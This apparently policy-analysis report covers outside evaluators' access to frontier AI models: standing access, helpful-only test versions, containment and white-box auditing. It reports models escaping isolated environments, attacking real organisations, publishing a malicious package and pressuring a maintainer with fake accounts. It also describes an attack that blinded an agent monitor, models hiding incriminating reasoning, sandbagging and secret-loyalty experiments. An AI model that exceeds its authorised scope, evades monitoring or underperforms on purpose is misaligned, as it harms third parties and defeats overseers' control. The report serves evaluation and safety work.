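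METR refuses industry money but acknowledges that it still relies on good working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. That is a reasonable editorial standard, but METR also avoided inviting prominent comparisons between companies, which many readers would have wanted.

Later in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two but could not query the model involved. As with the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not an agreed description of the project's scope and terms.

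### Standing access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised similar access. Anthropic gave details in *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
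| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they see | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | What falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions in narrow, predefined categories | The assessors, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

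The METR team at Anthropic has company laptops and office space. Employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture details because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it.

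CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR can publish without prior approval. METR can also say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This improves on the GPT-5.6 Sol terms, since the company can no longer block a conclusion just because it rests on private information. OpenAI's assessors can also publish independently, but how freely will depend on how broadly OpenAI defines "confidential" and how often it asks for delays.

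Not everyone who tests Anthropic's models has these rights. Only METR is in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval before publishing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists freedom to publish among its four conditions for evaluating frontier models, so the lowest tier does not meet one of Anthropic's own conditions.

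The lowest tier is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's principles, which bar developers from redacting unfavourable findings, because a company that can refuse publication altogether can withhold those findings without redacting them. SecureBio could still decline an assignment or, if the contract allowed it, disclose that it could not publish.

### Standing access or a single test

The best argument for standing access is what METR found when it had internal access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored,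 and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An evaluator testing a model through an API could not realistically have found either problem.

A single test also goes out of date because companies keep changing their internal models, tools and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators who stay on can check whether a fix worked and start investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol summary that a model that misbehaves less may have improved or may have learned to evade monitoring, and that evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release test without deep access to internal systems.

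This access brings evaluators closer to the company, and people who share an office with its staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues who are not embedded review their findings. Anthropic's confidentiality rules make such a review difficult. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Some separation is necessary, since METR also works inside OpenAI, but Anthropic could let at least one METR researcher who is not embedded review the team's work.

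In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The number of people needed depends on the task. Charnock and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, but those inspectors check a fairly stable plant against established rules, while METR's team has to invent many of its tests as the company changes. Krell's worry therefore seems justified if anyone treats the team's work as a complete audit, and less so if the team chooses a few important systems and reports which ones it did not reach.

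Embedded projects probably burden evaluators more than companies, because so few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues warn that these projects may take staff away from tests before release. For some risks, losing those tests would outweigh the benefits of embedding. For example, to find out whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, an evaluator needs biologists and the right versions of the model far more than a place inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also consider tests of the final checkpoint important and say that these typically need only API access.

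For a signatory, standing access therefore adds to the tests in Appendix 3.5. METR's team at Anthropic could carry out the outside evaluation for loss of control if it tested each new model before release. Anthropic would still need qualified evaluators for biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, unless an exception applied. An embedded team can start work on the next model sooner, because its contract, security checks and working relationships are already in place.

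## Providing the model version with the fewest safeguards

Once a contract is in place, the provider has to decide which version of the model the evaluators will test. The version that customers will use is often the wrong one for measuring dangerous capabilities, because its safeguards are meant to stop it from helping with the tasks that evaluators need it to attempt, and a grader normally marks a refusal or a blocked answer as a failure.

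### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a model is given 100 tasks in dangerous biology. It refuses 40 and solves 42 of the other 60, or 70%. Its score is 42%, though it may be able to solve 70% of the whole set. If the provider's risk tier starts at 60%, the refusals alone could keep the model out of that tier.

A tester who has only this version can try to correct the score. Leaving out the refused tasks gives 70%, on the assumption that they are no harder than the rest. Counting every refusal as a success gives 82%, the most the model could have scored. The true figure could be anywhere between 42% and 82%, which is too wide a range for the tester to tell whether the model has reached the tier.

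OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both the plain score and the score with refusals counted as successes. In four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI compared these with an "indicative threshold" based on how well human experts do:

| Test | Plain score | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems, some with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
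| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Know-how that is rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are scored changes the outcome only in the know-how test, where the model refused 16 of the 60 questions. Without those 16, it answered 38 of 44 correctly, or 86%, so it passes the threshold whether refusals are excluded or counted as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on the same test and 83.8% with refusals counted as successes. On uncorrected scores alone, both models would fall below the threshold.

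Counting refusals as successes can also mislead, because a model that becomes more cautious will look more capable. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in the reported scores to safety training.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which works well when there are few of them. In SecureBio's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older model Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the questions. Its score was therefore based on less than a tenth of the test, and the questions it answered were probably not representative of the rest.

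It can be hard to tell what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.5 often declined a task and then did part of it anyway, for instance by offering a "safer" alternative that contained the answer. In one protein-design task, every run included a refusal, yet many answers met several grading criteria.

### What each safeguard hides

A public model usually has several safeguards, and removing one may leave the others in place.

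| Safeguard | How it works | What removing it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output filters | Separate classifiers block dangerous requests or answers | How the model itself responds to those requests |
| System prompt | Standing instructions from the provider come before the user's request | How the model behaves without them, as it might in another company's product |
| Account-level limits | The provider caps usage and applies stricter rules to accounts that look risky | What the model can do over many attempts, or for a user who has aroused no suspicion |
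| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Abilities that it otherwise refuses to show |

System prompts can have a large effect on a model's behavior. After its models broke into outside systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools) could cut the rate more than 100-fold.

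Account-level limits can also interfere with evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that rate limits may prevent evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically significant result. Stricter rules for suspicious accounts can also affect evaluators, because someone who repeatedly asks about pathogens to test a model looks much like someone trying to misuse it. OpenAI applies such rules to accounts it considers higher risk, and Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from those accounts.

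A provider can turn off filters, system prompts and account limits for a particular evaluator without changing the model. But refusal training alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so removing it requires another version of the model.

### "Filters off", "helpful-only" and "railfree"

Companies use several terms for models with reduced safeguards, and an evaluator needs to know which one it is getting.

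A model can still refuse requests when its filters are off because of its safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that ran without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse but kept their safety training. Anthropic distinguishes these models from the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in testing, which lack that training.

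OpenAI's evaluators call a helpful-only version "railfree". SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* treats the two terms as synonyms and defines such models as having their system-level guardrails disabled and showing no "learned refusal behavior". For Astra, OpenAI used the label "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". The prefix suggests the company removed refusals only for biology, so an evaluator who wants to test the same version for hacking should first ask whether it still refuses hacking requests.

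One of SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the distinction matters. The task was to design genetic sequences that get past the checks DNA synthesis companies run on their orders. OpenAI had turned off its biological filters for the whole assessment, but the version it planned to release still refused the task outright, so testing only that version would not have shown whether the model could do it. The railfree version set a record and reliably found a known way around one commercial screening system, though the method would be inconvenient to carry out.

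A helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. In one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, the normal version of Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. In a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, the normal version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. These gaps could be noise, or the different training could have slightly changed the model's other abilities. OpenAI reported the higher score in the protein test. This makes sense for any test meant to find the most a model can do, so evaluators should ideally have both versions.

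### Whether a provider must build one

Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires access, "as appropriate", to the model version or versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Samwald and colleagues give a helpful-only version, "if it exists", as an example. That condition applies only to the example. Every model has some version with the fewest safeguards, so a provider that has never made a helpful-only version may still have to provide a version with its filters off.

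On its own, Appendix 3.4 does not require a provider to build a helpful-only version. But Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the skill of likely misusers, and Appendix 3.4 also calls for enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that might artificially lower the results. A provider therefore can't justify leaving a large number of refusals in its results by saying it had no other version.

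OpenAI and Anthropic both use helpful-only versions, so it would be difficult to argue that making one goes beyond the state of the art. The most reasonable reading is that a provider needs one whenever refusals leave real doubt about the level of risk and no other method can remove that doubt. The test on published lab protocols, for example, did not require one, because Astra would have stayed below the threshold even if it had answered every refused question correctly.

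A provider without a helpful-only version has a few other options, all with some cost in accuracy.

Testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples, in this case of answering instead of refusing. In the model card for its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could remove refusals this way. Appendix 3.2 therefore gives testers a strong reason to try fine-tuning any model that people can download, because misusers can do the same. Hurried fine-tuning can damage the model's other abilities, which would lead testers to underestimate it again. They can check for this by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless tasks. If the fine-tuned model scores 5 points lower on ordinary biology, its score on dangerous biology is probably too low as well.

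Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, require no training or access to the weights, but they become less useful as safeguards improve. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If attempts were independent, a tester would need two or three tries on average to get an answer from Sol and about 12 from Astra. Long tasks are harder still, because a refusal at any step can end the run and an elaborate jailbreak may distract the model from the task.

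A provider could also offer a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from before refusal training. This avoids the refusals, but the checkpoint lacks anything the model learned afterwards. If none of these methods works well, the provider can still count every refusal as a success and base its safeguards on the resulting score, which is the highest possible. This is cautious and takes little effort, but it may lead the provider to restrict a model that is less dangerous than its score suggests.

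### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it gave outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also received an early version of the safeguards. By mid-2026 OpenAI was giving some evaluators railfree versions. It gave METR a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol along with the final checkpoint, and gave SecureBio both railfree and safeguarded versions of Astra.

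| Model | Who tested it | Version | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Filters off, refusal training kept | Biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Filters off, with and without refusal training | Biology |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint and railfree version | Software and autonomy |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Normal and helpful-only versions | Biology |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Pre-release checkpoint, "bio-railfree" version and two safeguarded versions | Biology |
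| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with an outside partner | Filters off, safety training kept | Hacking |

SecureBio's access improved considerably between April and June 2026. When it tested GPT-5.5, two of its experts could not determine how much the model knew about their own fields because it refused so many of their questions. SecureBio also had difficulty drawing conclusions from its protein-design tasks because the model refused most of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's experts could question a railfree version.

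In these examples, helpful-only versions went mainly to people testing biology, while in Anthropic's hacking tests only the filters were turned off. One plausible reason is that models will often attempt a hacking exercise if the instructions present it as a legitimate test, whereas a question about a dangerous virus is harder to present that way. None of the evaluators in the table tested for harmful manipulation, the Code's fourth named risk, though refusals could also hide a model's ability to manipulate.

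CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, says that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. So a company that told the AI Office that such access was impractical would have to explain why other developers can provide it.

### When tests reached real systems

A model that answers everything is useful to criminals as well as evaluators. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only version in a cyberattack. They consider such risks manageable with ordinary controls, such as accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person needs. But in 2026 the models themselves caused more serious trouble, during hacking tests run by honest evaluators.

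In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and in September it added a fourth. All four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. The models were instructed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

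Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued the attack after noting in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

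Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had wrongly been told that everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded instead that the models had shown "biased reasoning", by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points.

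The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in July, while testing Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. This time the internet access was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 kept attacking even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so a misunderstanding about what was real can't be the whole explanation. A better prompt might have prevented some of the damage in Anthropic's cases, but evaluators can't rely on a prompt to contain a model like this.

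During internal hacking tests in July, OpenAI's models exploited previously unknown flaws to get out of an isolated environment and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI had not applied the system prompts, classifiers and other controls that it uses for customers, and it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests.

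Missing safeguards made all these incidents more likely or more damaging. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three of its incidents, but the tests could not have measured hacking ability properly with those classifiers on. The models' own training also made a difference. OpenAI reports that in its test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. A provider shouldn't assume that the helpful-only version of a well-behaved model will be as restrained, because removing refusals could weaken that restraint too.

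### What containment would need

Under Appendix 3.4, signatories are to consider the risks that deeper access poses to "model security" and take "appropriate security measures for the evaluations". The better reading is that these measures must keep the model inside the test environment as well as prevent its theft, since the Code's stated aim is to assess and reduce systemic risk, including loss of control. A narrower reading that covers only theft would leave out the harm in these incidents, in which models broke into the systems of other organisations and, in OpenAI's case, into parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

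The environment should be offline unless the test needs a connection, and someone should check this from inside the environment before the runs begin. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the machines could reach the internet. The check should also cover indirect routes. OpenAI's isolated environment could contact an internal service for installing software, and that service had its own internet connection, which the models learned to use. For the Astra evaluations, OpenAI used an updated version of the same hacking benchmark that stays offline and doesn't allow models to install packages during a run.

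Developers can also monitor evaluations live. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

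Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can miss misbehaviour, however. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught this behaviour reliably. OpenAI says that Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Testers therefore need to monitor a model's network activity as well as what it writes.

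A provider can give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards and still contain and monitor it. Filters that block answers lower the model's score, but network barriers and alerts to a human usually don't, so the provider can remove the filters and keep the other measures. If the provider monitors an outside evaluator's tests, it needs the evaluator's permission to log them. Alternatively, the evaluator could run the monitor itself and give the provider a way to stop the test.

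The tasks also need careful design. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The benchmark in OpenAI's incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Removing broken tasks and giving the model an explicit way to give up would make it less likely to look for answers elsewhere, but neither replaces isolation.

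Outside evaluators have to meet the same standard. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that want to run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A small evaluator may struggle to afford this level of security. The provider could host the test environment instead, but the evaluator would then depend even more on the provider and need assurance that its test questions stayed private.

Isolation also makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when that realism is worth the risk. For many tests, evaluators could copy the websites and software that the model needs into a closed network. If a test needs a live connection, evaluators could restrict the model to a few approved addresses whose owners have agreed to take part.

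## Deciding how much of the model's internals and documentation evaluators see

Evaluators testing the same version of a model can learn very different amounts about it, depending on their access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access lets an evaluator see or change some of the model's internals, and white-box access gives access to all of them. Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers this access, as well as information such as the system prompt and past test results. Deeper access helps evaluators avoid more errors, but it also gives them more information that could leak.

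### From outputs to gradients

Most outside evaluators work with outputs alone, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Outputs are enough for tests using question sets, long practical tasks and jailbreaks, and they reveal little to evaluators beyond an unreleased model's abilities. But testers cannot try every prompt, because there are more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025). The worst behaviour they find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

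A raw chain of thought is also text, so it usually counts as black-box access. It can show why a model failed a task, such as a broken tool, a decision to refuse or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave several assessors direct access for this reason. A summary might omit the sentence that reveals the cause. However, if raw reasoning leaked, a competitor could train its own model to imitate it, and the reasoning of a version without safeguards could contain dangerous instructions. A model can also omit its real reasons, so an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than an incriminating one.

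The first level of access to a model's internals is access to its token probabilities. Before writing each token, a model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. It converts these scores into probabilities and normally picks a token at random according to them. An evaluator who can see the probabilities does not have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

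Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, and the model gives C a probability of 30%. An evaluator who asks 10 times will get C three times on average, but could easily get it once or five times. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would take 2,100 attempts (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01²), while an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read the 30% from a single run.

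The difference is larger for rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, though only for that exact wording.

Probabilities help less when a model reasons before it answers, because the final answer depends on the reasoning, which the evaluator still has to sample. They also can't make up for a test with too few questions. The main security concern is that probabilities reveal something about the model's design. A model computes its many thousands of logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough logits can work out its length, which is a clue to the model's size.

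Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator test whether a seemingly missing ability is only suppressed, and whether safeguards would survive fine-tuning by customers. This testing leaves the evaluator with a dataset and a method for bringing out dangerous abilities, both of which could help criminals if they leaked.

White-box access also gives evaluators the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Evaluators can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect activation patterns associated with deception, or they can alter the activations to steer the model's behaviour. Gradients measure how much a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, so evaluators can use them to search systematically for jailbreaks. These methods may reveal information that is missing from the model's outputs. This access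 also carries the greatest risk of theft, because someone with enough of this data could reconstruct parts of the model.

### What internals added in experiments

Che and colleagues compared prompting with tampering, which means changing a model's weights or activations. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small downloadable model. They had trained most of these versions to "unlearn" dangerous biology, and then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

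The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The unlearning method that removed the most knowledge without damaging the model's other abilities cut this to 26%, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. Fine-tuning probably overstates what ordinary users could get from a closed model, since most of them can't change its weights, but it is still more useful than the 28% as a cautious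 estimate of what a future jailbreak might recover. The main limitation is that all 65 models were versions of one small model.

Detecting sandbagging is harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that weren't.

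The probes did better than the prompts and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger. But they also gave false alarms on harmless quirks that the red team had added, such as overusing double negatives. In a second phase, the blue team could train the models, and a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. Training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. For a release decision, recovering the ability may be enough, because the provider mainly needs to know what the model can do. But real sandbagging could be harder to undo than a password that researchers trained into a model.

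A follow-up study gave a less favourable picture of white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made 10 guesses about its behaviour. When the agent used ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

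| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, with a second model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side of a chat, with varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of the answer, with varied inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models trained more strongly not to confess. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads. On one hidden behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, a tool that translates activations into readable concepts raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

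The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a skilled human might use activations better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that the hidden behaviours came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that emerge naturally. Internals can still reveal what outputs don't. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that often found substantial bias where a black-box test had found little.

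These experiments strongly support giving evaluators fine-tuning access when a provider claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The case for access to activations is weaker and depends on whether the evaluator has a method that works. The successful black-box tools in *AuditBench* needed more control than an ordinary chat window gives, so evaluators should ask for full control over the input format before they ask for gradients.

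### What evaluators get wrong without information

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams must receive information that includes model specifications (with the system prompt), relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The appropriate information depends on the risk and the evaluation method. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the information must be.

An evaluator who hasn't seen the system prompt can mistake the effect of an instruction for a lack of ability. If the prompt tells the model to keep chemistry answers short, the model may score lower for leaving out steps it could have given. The model specification describes how the provider intends the model to behave, so an evaluator without it may not know whether an odd answer is a fault or what the provider intended.

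Evaluators can use information about training data to detect contamination behind a high score or to explain a low one. If the provider removed virology papers and the model then fails a virology test, the evaluator might conclude that the model can't help an attacker, although an attacker could paste the missing papers into the prompt. An evaluator who knew about the filtering would also test the model with those papers in the prompt. *Expanding External Access* (Charnock et al.) also suggests disclosing how common dangerous topics are in each language, which could warn an evaluator not to test only in English.

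Without the provider's test sets, an evaluator can't check whether a reassuring score comes from broken or easy questions. The provider's past results also help evaluators find faults in their own work. If a model scored 60% on a hacking test when the provider ran it but scores 45% when the outside evaluator runs the same test, the evaluator's tools may be too weak. Without the provider's result, the evaluator might mistake 45% for the model's limit.

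Evaluators have received very different amounts of this information. Charnock and colleagues note that METR once had only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a comparison could reveal a serious disagreement but gives little evidence about the quality of either test. For other assessments, OpenAI supplied "select evaluation results", but an evaluator who sees only what the provider selects can't know what is missing. METR got much more from Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public report.

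Information can sometimes replace access. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that criminals could do with them. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors. Their recommendations led it to change its final procedure. Such a review can improve a provider's own evaluation, but it can't replace the outside testing that Appendix 3.5 requires.

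Some problems are also unlikely to show up in documents. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to secretly favour a particular party. Standard black-box techniques never detected this, even when the auditors knew what triggered the behaviour. Detection rose only modestly once they knew whom the model favoured. A provider that didn't know about such a loyalty couldn't disclose it, though records of the training data might contain clues.

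### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort what evaluators receive into model access, information and time, and combine these into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The first two give evaluators at least 20 business days for testing, and the third gives them more.

| Level and matching standard in the Code | Model access | Information | Suggested use |
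| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, "best practice" | Outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | Detailed test methods, settings and tool configurations | Large increases in capability |
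| AL3, "more innovative" | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The levels make it much easier to describe what an evaluator received. For example, "AL1 with no helpful-only version" is more informative than "early access". But the labels need some care, because Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as "minimal information" even though it includes details of how the filters work. They also class some access to activations as grey-box, but the list for AL2 does not include activations.

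Their match with the Code is less convincing. The three standards come from the glossary's definition of "appropriate", where they are alternative ways to meet a test of need, so a signatory can't comply just by choosing a level from the list.

AL1 is the hardest to defend as a general minimum. Samwald and colleagues require both evaluations and elicitation to be at least state of the art, so if AL2 is the state of the art, many full assessments will need it. AL1 would be enough when black-box tests leave no serious doubt, for example when a model that doesn't refuse and has good tools fails even the easy tasks.

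"Best practice" depends on what providers accept, and it is also a doubtful name for AL1. Charnock and colleagues base the level partly on what companies were doing and partly on what the Code calls for. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so even AL1 was more than some leading companies provided.

The line between AL2 and AL3 depends on whose practice counts as the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues place white-box access beyond it because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed model. But the state of the art includes the forefront of research, and researchers routinely use activations and gradients, both named in Appendix 3.4, on downloadable models. A provider's own evaluators, covered by the same clause, can also use internals without sending them to another organisation.

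The mixed results in *AuditBench* make it hard to argue that every evaluation needs access to activations. It is better to ask which error could change the release decision and what access would prevent it. If evaluators suspect the model has hidden biology knowledge, they probably need to fine-tune it. If a probe has worked on similar models, they may need activations. A persuasion study with human volunteers might not need either kind of access.

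Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information, so they may have misjudged what companies provide. They also say the Code is open to interpretation, the levels will need updating, and using best-practice or state-of-the-art methods does not guarantee compliance.

### Providers' objections and the available remedies

The industry submission *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected that "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators went far beyond existing norms, and asked for the Code to recognise alternatives such as bug bounties and outside research after release. Elsewhere it objected that detailed technical documentation could expose trade secrets and that frequent reports would divert safety staff. The final Code addresses the first objection by requiring "adequate" access instead, but the concerns about secrecy and staff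 time also apply to evaluations.

Theft is a reasonable concern when an evaluator wants gradients or a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold the chain of thought or a list of training topics. The Code also handles security mainly by requiring precautions. Appendix 3.5 keeps the duty to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased model parameters, so a provider can vet an evaluator who needs that access.

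| Remedy | How it works | Known use by outsiders on closed frontier models by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access through an interface | The model stays on the provider's servers, which return only agreed data | Common for outputs; some use for chains of thought, token probabilities and fine-tuning |
| On-site work | Evaluators use the provider's offices or equipment | METR at Anthropic, and METR with Redwood Research at OpenAI |
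| Least privilege | Each person gets only what the task requires, for a limited time | METR's work at Anthropic restricted who could read the findings |
| Secure enclave | Isolated hardware runs agreed code without showing either side the other's data | None known |

An interface keeps the weights on the provider's servers, but an evaluator could still learn about the model's design by collecting many token probabilities. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of outputs to make theft harder. These limits also hamper honest evaluators, so the provider should set a higher limit for the evaluator's account and watch for unusual use.

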